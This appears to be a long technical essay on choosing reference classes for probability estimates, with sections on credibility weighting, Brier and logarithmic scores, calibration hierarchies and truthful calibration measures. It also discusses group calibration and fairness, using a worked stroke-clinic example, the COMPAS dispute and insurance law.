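With data on 1,000 patients, AIC selects the two-factor forecaster, and the smoker under 60 has an estimated risk of 15%. With 100 patients, it selects the age forecaster, and the estimate is 10%, although the patient and the true rates are the same. AIC estimates which set of classes will predict best across all patients, given the amount of data available. This is useful to know, but it doesn't identify the class to which this patient belongs.

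Cheng doesn't claim to solve the general problem, since nobody knows how to find the single best model. Courts only have to choose the better of the classes the two sides propose, and he thinks the criteria do that well. But a lawyer can search for a class before proposing it. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that a preference for simple models cannot prevent overfitting if analysts design a model after seeing the data, or compare a great many models without good reason to consider them. If an expert tries 1,000 ways of dividing the population and submits the one that fits best, AIC penalises only the rates in the submitted model, not the search. The court would need to know what else the expert tried, or to test the class on cases the expert had not seen.

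Franklin prefers to select the relevant facts first, those that correlate with the outcome and don't merely repeat other facts, and then to use everyone who shares all of them. He doubts that having few parameters is valuable in itself, because some methods with many parameters predict just as well, provided they don't overfit. Analysts can check for overfitting by leaving out each case in turn and seeing how well the remaining cases predict it. Franklin's method picks out the smokers under 60 in the clinic. It doesn't determine a base rate when that class is too small or empty and the broader classes have different rates, as with Jones.

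### Whether neural networks escape the trade-off

Buchholz argued in 2023 that deep neural networks, models with many layers of adjustable weights, overcome the reference class problem in some settings. In this argument, each recorded feature of a case helps define its class, so a dataset with thousands of features defines very narrow classes, and a large number of cases makes the statistics reliable. A classical statistical model with that many features would fit the noise, and one simple enough to avoid this would leave out features that matter.

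Some large networks behave differently. Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that as a model grows, its error on new cases first falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where the model can fit every training case exactly, and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. This may be because the usual training procedure tends to find solutions with small weights, which give little or no influence to features that don't help prediction. Buchholz concludes that such a network uses all and only the relevant features, so it predicts from a class that is both narrow and homogeneous in a predictive sense.

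Buchholz limits the claim to problems with very many features per case, such as classifying images, and admits that training can stop short of the best fit and that slight changes to the input can fool many networks. The argument also concerns predicting a value or a category, not a probability. That restriction matters in a clinic because a patient's records do not determine whether the patient will have a stroke, whereas a photograph's pixels nearly determine whether it shows a cat. A network that fitted every past stroke exactly would give a probability near 100% to each patient who had one and near 0% to everyone else, but new patients with the same records would not all have the same outcomes as the past patients did.

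A network that predicts strokes well may still be a better forecaster than any of the four in the clinic, but somebody has to choose which people to train and check it on. Buchholz's argument is much more about which facts to use than which population to draw them from.

### Weighting the narrow rate and the broad rate

The rules so far pick one class and ignore the others. Actuaries, who often have to set a price for a small group of policyholders, combine a narrow class with a broad one:

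estimate = Z × narrow rate + (1 − Z) × broad rate, where Z = n / (n + k)

Here *n* is the number of cases in the narrow class, and *Z*, a number between 0 and 1, is that class's *credibility*. The Actuarial Standards Board (2014), which sets standards for US actuaries, gives guidance on assigning *Z*.

Suppose the broad rate is 20%, the narrow class has an observed rate of 5%, and *k* is 80. If the narrow class has 20 cases, one of which had the outcome, the weight on its rate, *Z*, is 20/(20 + 80), or 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%. If it has 320 cases, 16 of which had the outcome, *Z* is 320/(320 + 80), or 0.8, and the estimate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. The first estimate stays closer to the broad rate because one outcome in 20 cases is weak evidence that the class differs from the rest.

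The constant *k* is the number of cases at which the narrow and broad rates get equal weight. It equals the chance variation of a single outcome divided by the variation in true rates between classes, so when classes differ little, *k* is large and a narrow class needs many cases before its own rate counts for much. With a broad rate of 20%, a *k* of 80 means that the true rates of the classes typically lie about 4.4 points from 20%. If they typically lay 10 points away, *k* would be 15, and the class with 20 cases would get an estimate of 11%. If they lay only 2 points away, *k* would be about 400, and the estimate would be 19%.

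We can also think of *k* as a number of imaginary cases. Setting it to 80 is equivalent to adding 80 cases at the broad rate, 16 of them with the outcome, to the observed cases. If one of 20 observed cases had the outcome, the estimate is 17 in 100.

The next table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from using each rate alone and from using a weighted average of them, when *k* is 80 and the broad rate is 20%.

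| Cases in the narrow class | Narrow rate alone | Broad rate alone | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | 4.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 80 | 4.4 points | 4.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 320 | 2.2 points | 4.4 points | 2.0 points |

With only 20 cases, the narrow rate is twice as far off as the broad rate, even though the narrow class is more relevant. The weighted estimate is more accurate than either at every sample size, but with 20 cases it is only slightly more accurate than the broad rate.

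An analyst can estimate *k* from a collection of similar classes. If each class has 100 cases and a true rate near 20%, chance alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the observed standard deviation is 6 points, the true rates must differ too. Their standard deviation is √(36 − 16) ≈ 4.5 points, which makes *k* roughly 80. With only a handful of classes, this estimate is very uncertain, and choosing *k* becomes a matter of judgment.

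The formula is best on average over many classes, but it can be unfair to any one of them. If the class with 20 cases has a true rate of 5%, its members get an estimate more than three times that rate until the insurer has more data about them. Small and unusual groups suffer most, because they have little data and resemble the broad class least.

The formula also doesn't specify which broad class to use. Suppose the clinic has followed only 20 smokers under 60, of whom three had strokes, and that *k* is 80. If the broad class is all smokers, whose rate is 25%, the estimate is 23%. If it is everyone under 60, whose rate is 10%, the estimate is 11%. The clinic offers the drug when the estimated risk is at least 20%, so the choice of broad class determines whether the patient is offered it.

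Statisticians handle this with *hierarchical models*, also called multilevel models. These estimate the rates of all the classes together, assuming that the rates vary around a shared pattern, and estimate the amount of variation from the same data. In the simplest version, the pattern is a single average, which gives the actuaries' formula. The pattern can also include the effects of age and smoking. In the clinic, being under 60 lowers the rate by 10 points from the overall 20%, and smoking raises it by 5, so a model that adds these effects predicts 15% for smokers under 60. The estimate then moves from the rate in that class's own data towards 15%, and the clinic doesn't have to choose between all smokers and everyone under 60 as the reference class.

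This works so well because the clinic's invented rates happen to add up exactly. If smoking were much more dangerous for younger people, the additive prediction would be too low, and only data on smokers under 60 could correct it. A hierarchical model would treat Alfred the same way, replacing the missing data on Canadian scouts with an assumption about how the two facts combine. Because the assumption is written into the model, others can see it and test it as data arrive.

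### What the class is for

An insurer also has to consider how customers will respond to prices based on a class. Suppose the clinic's 1,000 patients buy insurance that pays £10,000 for a stroke. At the population rate of 20%, the insurer breaks even by charging everyone £2,000. Non-smokers under 60 have an expected cost of only £500, and if they all leave, the rate among the other 750 is 25%, so the price rises to £2,500. If the smokers under 60 then leave, the rate rises to 30%, and if the non-smokers over 60 follow, it reaches 35%. Actuaries call this *adverse selection*. The process may stop early, because many real customers would pay somewhat more than their expected cost for the security, but it gives insurers a reason, which doctors don't have, to use narrower classes.

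The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005) has much in common with the philosophers' rules. Actuaries should make classes homogeneous enough for their purpose and large enough for credible statistics, and should use professional judgment when the two conflict. The characteristics that define a class must be related to the outcome, but actuaries don't have to show that they cause it. The characteristics should also be hard to manipulate, so "vision corrected to no better than 20/100" is acceptable and "blindness" is not. The Board also includes considerations that Reichenbach and Salmon didn't have to address, such as cost, industry practice and the law.

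Actuaries may also use different classes for different purposes, such as setting prices and deciding how much money to hold in reserve. This is reasonable outside insurance too. A clinic might give each patient a probability based on age and smoking, and audit the forecasts in much finer groups. A forecaster who has to be right in many overlapping groups can aim for multicalibration, which means being calibrated in every group to within a set tolerance.

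The Actuarial Standards Board's draft revision of *Risk Classification*, open for comment until May 2024, would require actuaries to have a rational explanation for each characteristic they use, one that is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", and to consider the potential for unintended bias. The Board did not adopt the revision in 2025.

### Classes that the law rules out

Some classes are statistically sound but illegal to use. A 2004 EU directive banned sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services, with an exception for insurance. According to JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011), Article 5(2) let countries permit proportionate differences in premiums and benefits where relevant and accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the exception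 in Belgium's Constitutional Court, which referred the question to the EU's highest court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (1 March 2011) struck down the exception that let insurers use sex to set individual premiums, because it had no time limit and so conflicted with the goal of equal treatment. This reasoning did not depend on whether the insurers' statistics were accurate. The ruling took effect on 21 December 2012, according to the New Law Journal's *European Union—Equality of treatment of men and women—Insurance* (2011).

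Suppose 12% of insured men and 8% of insured women make a claim in a given year, and there are equal numbers of each. An insurer that can't set prices by sex must use 10% for everyone. That forecast is calibrated for customers as a whole, but it is 2 percentage points too low for men and 2 too high for women. The insurer still has to know the separate rates, because its costs will rise if men buy more insurance and women buy less. Under the 2005 US standard, an actuary might still separate men and women when testing whether a system can survive, even if its prices ignore gender.

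Shonubi's case raises a similar issue because the appeal court insisted on "specific evidence". *The Specific Evidence Rule* argues that whether to require such evidence is a political decision that reflects values such as personal autonomy, not a scientific finding. Statistics can measure how much accuracy a court or an insurer loses by excluding a reference class, but not whether the loss is worth it.

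Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The 2009 version of a widely used equation, CKD-EPI, also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher measured filtration on average at the same creatinine level. In 2021 Inker and colleagues published a version without race. The equation estimates a bodily function rather than a probability, but its developers also had to choose between one pooled average and separate averages for two groups.

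Inker and colleagues compared the old and new equations with direct measurements of kidney filtration, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. The old equation's estimates were typically 3.7 units too high for Black participants and 0.5 too high for everyone else. The new equation's estimates were typically 3.6 too low for Black participants and 3.9 too high for everyone else.

Doctors diagnose kidney disease and refer patients for transplants when estimated kidney function falls below fixed thresholds. With the new equation, Black patients reach those thresholds sooner than before, and other patients reach them later. To find out whether this improves care, an evaluator has to compare outcomes for Black and other patients separately, which means still recording race even though the equation no longer uses it.

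## Scoring probabilities against what happened

All four forecasters pass the ordinary calibration check, so the clinic still has to rank them after it has chosen its comparison population and recorded who had a stroke. Evaluators usually rank forecasters with a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, and then average the numbers over all cases.

### Scores that favour honest forecasts

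The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known scoring rule in 1950:

Brier score = average of (*f* − *y*)²

Here *f* is the forecast, and *y* is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. The population forecaster predicts 20% for everyone, so each of the 200 patients who have a stroke adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and each of the other 800 adds 0.2² = 0.04. The average is 0.160.

The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

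logarithmic score = average of −ln(*f*) if the outcome occurred, or −ln(1 − *f*) if it did not

Lower is better for both scores. Both also give forecasters a reason to state the probability they really believe. Suppose a doctor believes that a patient's risk is 15% but considers writing down some other number, *q*. The Brier score the doctor should expect is

0.15 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.85 × *q*² = 0.1275 + (*q* − 0.15)²

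The doctor can't change the 0.1275, and the other term is smallest when *q* is 15%. In general, stating *q* while believing *p* worsens the score by (*q* − *p*)² on average, as *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) notes.

Some sensible-looking formulas don't have this property. If the clinic scored doctors by the size of the difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, the doctor would expect a penalty of 0.255 for writing 15% and only 0.15 for writing 0%. Doctors who wanted good scores would write 0% for every patient whose risk they believed was below 50%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score *strictly proper* if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe.

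The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize errors differently. A doctor who believes a risk is 15% expects to lose an extra 0.01 on the Brier score by writing either 5% or 25%. On the logarithmic score, the expected extra loss is 0.070 for writing 5% and 0.030 for writing 25%, so this score penalizes understating a small risk more than overstating it by the same amount. The difference between the scores is largest for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a software deployment a 1% chance of serious failure, another gives it a one-in-a-million chance, and it fails. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 13.8. A drawback of the logarithmic score is that a forecaster who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, however good the rest of their record is.

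In the clinic, both scores put the forecasters in the same order.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.1600 | 0.500 |
| Smoking | 0.1575 | 0.493 |
| Age | 0.1500 | 0.468 |
| Two-factor | 0.1475 | 0.458 |

### What the Brier score adds together

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

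- *Miscalibration* is the average squared gap between each forecast and the observed rate among the people who received it.
- *Resolution* is the average squared gap between those observed rates and the overall rate.
- *Uncertainty* is the overall rate multiplied by one minus the overall rate. It is the Brier score of a forecaster who gives everyone the overall rate.

Resolution is related to discrimination, but it depends on how far apart the groups' rates are as well as on their order. The table breaks down the scores of the four forecasters and of a version of the two-factor forecaster that doubles every forecast.

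| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1600 |
| Smoking | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 0.1575 |
| Age | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.16 | 0.1500 |
| Two-factor | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.16 | 0.1475 |
| Two-factor, doubled | 0.0525 | 0.0125 | 0.16 | 0.2000 |

The four calibrated forecasters' scores differ only because of resolution, which grows with the information they use. Doubling the probabilities leaves resolution unchanged but adds so much miscalibration that the forecaster does worse than someone who says 20% for everybody. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives a test of usefulness: a forecaster's resolution should be larger than the miscalibration.

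*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that every strictly proper score splits in the same way. Bröcker also proved that if one calibrated forecaster could reproduce another's forecasts from their own, the first forecaster's expected score is at least as good as the second's. The two-factor forecaster can reproduce the smoking forecaster's numbers by averaging, so its expected score is at least as good on any strictly proper score.

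The age and smoking forecasters can't reproduce each other's forecasts. Bröcker thought the ranking in such cases probably depends on the score, and it does in the following example. Suppose a blood test picks out 180 patients who are certain not to have a stroke. A forecaster with only this test gives them 0% and the other 820 patients 24.4%, and these forecasts are calibrated. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.1512, slightly worse than the age forecaster's 0.1500, but the logarithmic score is 0.456, better than the age forecaster's 0.468.

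Which forecaster is better depends on the decision, so neither ranking is the correct one. If a stroke does five times as much harm as the drug, as before, the clinic's total harm is 750 with the age forecaster and 820 with the blood test. If a stroke does 20 times as much harm, treatment is worthwhile when the risk of stroke exceeds 5%. The clinic then treats all 1,000 patients if it uses the age forecaster, but can avoid treating 180 of them if it uses the blood test.

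### Skill depends on the baseline

The uncertainty part of the Brier score depends on the patients, not the forecaster. In a clinic that saw only patients under 60, where the rate is 10%, a forecaster who gave everyone that rate would have a Brier score of 0.09. That looks better than the two-factor forecaster's 0.1475 in the full clinic, although the two-factor forecaster knows more about each patient. Gneiting and Raftery therefore say that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same cases.

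To allow for easy and hard populations, meteorologists compare a forecaster with a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts, and a skill of 0 means forecasts no better than the baseline. The baseline is usually a base rate, so someone has to choose its reference class. The two-factor forecaster's skill varies more than fourfold depending on this choice.

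| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Two-factor forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for the whole clinic | 0.1600 | 7.8% |
| Rates by smoking | 0.1575 | 6.3% |
| Rates by age | 0.1500 | 1.7% |

If the clinic's doctors already take age into account, 1.7% describes what the two-factor forecaster would add. The 7.8% mostly reflects older people's higher rate of strokes.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed that a badly chosen baseline can make forecasters with no skill seem skilful. They imagined a planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather, so forecasters can only state how often each kind of weather occurs on their island. Their skill should be zero. But if the evaluator pools the islands and uses one average rate as the baseline, the forecasters seem skilful, and the more the islands' climates differ, the more skilful they seem. For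 example, if the temperature is above zero on 80% of days on one island and 20% on the other, forecasters who state those rates have a Brier score of 0.16. The pooled rate of 50% scores 0.25, so their apparent skill is 36%.

Hamill and Juras found the same problem in real forecasts of January and February rainfall in the United States from 1979 to 2003. They used the *equitable threat score*, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no forecasts and about 0 for random guessing. When they pooled the whole country, the score for predicting more than 5 mm of rain in a day was about 0.415. When they sorted locations into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group and averaged the results, it was about 0.28.

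Pooling can also let one place dominate the score. In another of their simulations, forecasts had no skill on one island and were good on the other, with equitable threat scores of about 0 and 0.53. The pooled score was 0.50, close to the second island's, because the event was much more common there and that island supplied more than 98% of the correctly forecast events.

The clinic's age groups are like the islands. The age forecaster has a skill of 6.3% against the whole-clinic rate but no skill within either age group. Discrimination also depends on which patients are included. The two-factor forecaster's value falls from 0.70 across the whole clinic to 0.64 among patients under 60 and 0.56 among those over 60, because much of the 0.70 comes from ranking older patients above younger ones.

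Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each climate separately if there is enough data, and checking that the baseline gets a skill of zero before scoring anything else. They also suggest changing the event so that its rate is the same everywhere, such as "warmer than this island's median", which works for temperature but not for strokes. Scoring groups separately is harder with small samples, because each group's base rate is then uncertain.

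Skill scores are better for measuring improvement than for rewarding forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by misreporting. Murphy showed that for the Brier skill score this gain becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

### Two ladders of calibration

Scores combine calibration with resolution, so a doctor who wants to know whether "15%" can be taken at face value needs to check calibration separately. Dawid and a group of medical statisticians each ranked the possible checks from easy to strict. Under Höltgen's definition, forecasts are calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of times the outcome occurred in that set, and most of the checks differ only in which sets they use.

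Dawid starts with *overall* calibration, which requires the average forecast to match the overall rate. *Probability* calibration is the ordinary check that events given a particular forecast value happen at that rate, and all four of the clinic's forecasters pass it. *Subset* calibration requires forecasts to match outcomes in subsets chosen without looking at the outcomes or any facts about the cases, such as every second day. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% passes the first two tests but fails on the odd-numbered days, because they are either all wet or all dry. *Information-based* calibration, his strictest test, adds subsets that the forecaster's information can define, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain.

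Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues also define four levels of calibration in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*. *Mean* calibration is the same as Dawid's overall calibration. *Weak* calibration also requires that forecasts be neither too extreme nor too cautious. Analysts check this by fitting a line that relates the log of the observed odds to the log of the forecast odds. The line should have a slope of 1 and, with the slope held at 1, an intercept of 0. Suppose a forecaster gives half the patients 10% and the other half 90%, but the observed rates are 25% and 75%. The average forecast is right, but the slope of 0.5 shows that the forecasts are too extreme. *Moderate* calibration requires the observed rate to match the forecast at each forecast value, and *strong* calibration requires a match for every combination of the facts in the model.

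| Dawid | Van Calster and colleagues | What the clinic compares | Testable with finite data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Mean | All forecasts with all 200 strokes | Yes, with a few hundred patients |
| No equivalent | Weak | Slope and intercept with 1 and 0 | Yes, and suitable for small samples |
| Probability | Moderate | Everyone given 15% with their stroke rate | Yes, with a large sample |
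| Subset | No equivalent | For example, every second patient on the list | Yes for any one subset, but not for all of them |
| Information-based | Strong | Each combination of age and smoking | Only if there are few combinations and many patients in each |

Van Calster and colleagues' strictest level of calibration matches Dawid's only if the information base contains the same facts as the model. Van Calster and colleagues judge calibration relative to the facts in the model, so both the smoking forecaster and the population forecaster, whose model contains no facts, are strongly calibrated. Dawid judges calibration relative to the information the forecaster has, so a smoking forecaster who knew the patients' ages and ignored them would fail his check.

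Mean calibration is a weak requirement, but models in use can fail it. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of heart disease risk in 2 million British patients. The models discriminated about equally well, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model. But the Framingham model overestimated risk, so at a treatment threshold of 20% it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while QRISK2 selected 110.

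Weak calibration can also mislead, because a standard regression model always has a calibration slope of 1 and intercept of 0 on the data used to build it. In a simulation with 10,000 patients, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues left a strong interaction between two predictors out of the model. The model still had perfect weak calibration, and only a flexible curve of observed rates against forecasts revealed the error.

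Most clinics cannot achieve strong calibration. Another simulation used four facts about each patient, with three possible values each, which gives 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person, so the observed rate for those combinations was 0% or 100%. Predicted and observed rates still differed clearly when the model was built on 10,000 patients and tested on another 10,000. They matched almost perfectly only with 10 million patients for each step.

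They therefore recommend aiming for moderate calibration. They prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model do no worse overall than treating everyone or treating no one. In the clinic, either of those policies causes 1,000 units of harm, and none of the four forecasters causes more. This guarantee is modest, since it also covers the population forecaster, which helps nobody.

### Measuring calibration error

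Most models are not perfectly calibrated, and evaluators usually measure how far off they are with the *expected calibration error*, the average absolute gap between each forecast and the observed rate among the cases that received it. For the two-factor forecaster with doubled numbers, the gaps are 5, 15, 25 and 35 points, so the error is 20 points.

This works when a forecaster uses only four numbers. A model that gives one patient 15.2% and the next 15.3% may never repeat a forecast, and then each observed rate is 0% or 100%. Gopalan and Hu describe a population in which half the people are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to. A forecaster who says 50% for everyone has an error of zero. If the forecaster switches to 50.1% for those who will have the outcome and 49.9% for the rest, the error jumps to 49.9 points, although the forecasts are slightly better.

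Evaluators usually deal with this by sorting forecasts into *bins*, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the observed rate. The measured error then depends on where the bin boundaries fall. In Gopalan and Hu's example, an even number of equal-width bins puts a boundary at 50%, which separates the two forecasts and leaves the error near 50 points. With an odd number, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the error is zero.

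Calibration error also depends on the number of cases in each bin. Suppose 1,000 patients have risks near 20%, and a forecaster states every risk correctly. Chance alone produces an error of about 3 points with 10 bins of 100 patients, and about 10 points with 100 bins of 10 patients. An evaluator therefore can't interpret a model's calibration error of 3 points without knowing the number of bins and cases.

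Chance also makes uninformative forecasters look better calibrated than informative ones. If the clinic tested its four forecasters on 1,000 new patients with the same rates, the expected error would be about 1.0 point for the population forecaster, 1.4 for the age and smoking forecasters, and 1.9 for the two-factor forecaster. The two-factor forecaster is the most informative but would look the worst calibrated, because each of its four numbers applies to fewer patients.

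*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that expected calibration error gives forecasters a reason to misreport. It defines a measure as *truthful* if forecasters get the lowest expected error by stating the true probabilities. In one example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between a third and two thirds. A forecaster who states each one exactly has an expected calibration error of at least 33 percentage points, while one who always says 50% has an error that shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. The paper also proves that, on all the earlier measures it considers, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. A doctor judged on such a measure could look better by giving every patient the same risk.

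The Brier score is truthful, but it doesn't measure calibration, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster's score need not approach zero. Hartline and colleagues describe their measure as the first that is perfectly truthful and also detects miscalibration. For each cutoff between 0 and 1, the evaluator splits the cases into those with forecasts below it and those with forecasts above it, adds up the differences between forecast and outcome in each group, and squares each total. The measure is the sum of the two squares divided by the square of the number of cases, averaged over all cutoffs.

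Ordinary binned measures divide each bin's error by the number of cases in it, so chance adds more error when there are more bins. The new measure leaves out this division, so chance adds the same amount whatever the forecaster predicts, and a forecaster gains nothing by grouping people together. When the patients are a random sample, a calibrated forecaster's expected result is the Brier score divided by the number of patients, so the new measure ranks the clinic's four forecasters in the same order as the Brier score does. Miscalibration adds an amount that doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

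Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, extend the approach to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. They tested versions of an image classifier trained on different amounts of data. When they changed the number of bins from 5 to 2,000, the relationship between calibration and predictive quality reversed under an ordinary binned measure but not under the truthful measures.

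Weather forecasters see each day's result before making the next forecast, which gives them more ways to manipulate a calibration measure. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs nearly truthful measures for this setting. Under these measures, the incentive to misreport shrinks very quickly as the number of forecasts grows.

Calibration error, even when measured fairly, shouldn't be the basis for choosing a model. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a correction method that Gupta and Ramdas (2022) had rated best for image classifiers. The method sorts forecasts into bins and replaces each one with the observed rate in its bin. Across seven models that sorted pictures into 10 categories, it cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score to a seventh of what it had been. But the Brier score itself more than doubled,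 and the error rate rose from 5% to 11%. With 100 categories, the error rate rose from 22% to 52%.

Resin got better results with *isotonic regression*, which fits observed rates so that a higher forecast never gets a lower rate. After he smoothed the fitted curve and rescaled each picture's probabilities to add up to 100%, miscalibration fell and the models distinguished between categories as well as before.

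### How many cases a verdict needs

An observed rate differs from the true rate by chance, typically by one *standard error*, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a true rate *p* and *n* independent cases. Statisticians often treat a gap of two standard errors as evidence of a real difference. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to a group whose true rate is 10%. The gap is 0.10 and the standard error is 0.3/√*n*, so the gap equals two standard errors when √*n* = 6, or *n* = 36. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

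| True rate | Forecast | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 36 |
| 10% | 15% | 144 |
| 10% | 12% | 900 |
| 1% | 2% | 396 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 4,000 |

Halving the gap between a forecast and the true rate quadruples the number of cases needed to reject the forecast. For smokers under 60, whose true rate is 15%, the clinic needs 51 patients to reject the smoking forecaster's 25% and 204 to reject the age forecaster's 10%. It has 250, so it can reject both.

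These figures are minimums. With 36 cases, the 20% forecast implies about seven outcomes and the true rate would produce three or four on average, but chance could easily bring the count closer to seven. The evaluator would have only about an even chance of seeing a gap of two standard errors, and would need about 110 cases to have an 80% chance of rejecting the forecast.

Checking a whole range of forecasts takes more data. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues suggest at least 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it for a reliable calibration curve. The clinic, with 200 strokes among 1,000 patients, just meets this. An outcome with a rate of 1% would require 20,000 people. With less data, they think it reasonable to check only the slope and intercept. The 2019 paper advises against the common Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts patients into risk groups and produces a single p-value,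 because it often misses miscalibration and doesn't show its kind or size.

Ranking good forecasters can also take more data than rejecting a bad one. The two-factor forecaster's lead over the population forecaster on the Brier score reaches two standard errors after about 180 patients. Its lead over the age forecaster is only 0.0025 and takes about 940 patients to reach two standard errors.

All these numbers depend on the cases being independent. Hamill and Juras warn that forecasts for neighbouring places tend to be wrong together, so a thousand weather stations on one day provide much less evidence than a thousand separate days at one station. Similarly, if 100 software deployments share a bug that makes them all fail at once, they count as closer to one case than to 100.

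## Checking calibration in many groups at once

The age forecaster is calibrated across all the clinic's patients, yet predicts 25 too few strokes among smokers. An evaluator can find such errors by checking *group calibration*, which is calibration measured separately within named groups, such as smokers and non-smokers. Many writers on fairness think that passing this check also guarantees something to each person, because a score then "means the same thing" whichever group the person belongs to. This claim became important in a dispute over a tool that US courts use.

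### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe's COMPAS tool scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an analysis for the newsroom ProPublica, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) followed defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years and counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
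| Share arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with a higher-risk score, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |
| Of those not arrested again, share with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share with a lower-risk score | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica stressed the last two rows. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Defenders of COMPAS stressed the second row, because a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reported in the Washington Post in 2016 that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. Having nearly equal rates at the same score is a weaker property than the clinic's calibration, because a score of 7 is not a probability.

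Chouldechova (2017) and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017) proved that the two sides' demands were incompatible. When two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool that is calibrated in both cannot also have equal error rates in both.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which unequal error rates are nobody's fault. A forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80% on each of ten days in city A and 20% on each of ten days in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A could complain that the forecaster gave A's dry days a much higher chance of rain than B's, even though nobody could have known beforehand which of A's days would be dry.

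### Whether a calibrated score means the same for everyone

Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) considers the main statistical tests of fairness and rules out all but calibration within groups as requirements. In his example, people in two rooms each hold a coin marked with its chance of landing heads, and an algorithm reports the mark. The algorithm seems fair, but its error rates can differ between the rooms if the mix of coins differs. Its scores are still calibrated in both rooms, so they "have the same evidential value, regardless of the group". Without calibration, Hedden argues, anyone relying on a score would have to interpret it differently depending on the room, which looks like treating people differently because of their group.

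In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu replies that this argument assumes an answer to the reference class problem. In Hedden's example, the only fact that matters about each person is the mark on the coin, but real defendants belong to many groups. Hu imagines a tool that gives a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk, to people in eight equal-sized groups. The table shows how many of them have the outcome.

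| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The tool is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if we class her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we class her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. Jamal, a 35-year-old Black man, also has a score of 8, but his risk is 80% if we use his race, age and sex. Calibration by race therefore doesn't guarantee that the same score means the same risk for Emily and Jamal.

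Hu argues that adding "on average" to the claim doesn't help, because someone still has to say why race is the right group to average over. A defender might say that the claim is only about groups, so that white people's scores taken together mean the same as Black people's. Hu thinks this does little for Emily, since nobody receives a score "as a woman" and the average member of a group is a statistical fiction. Hedden's position lies between these two. He is concerned with unfairness to individuals because of their group, which can occur even when the group as a whole does not lose out. Hu objects that an official who acts only on the score is not thinking about any group, and that no statistic can show which of a person's many groups explains the error in their score.

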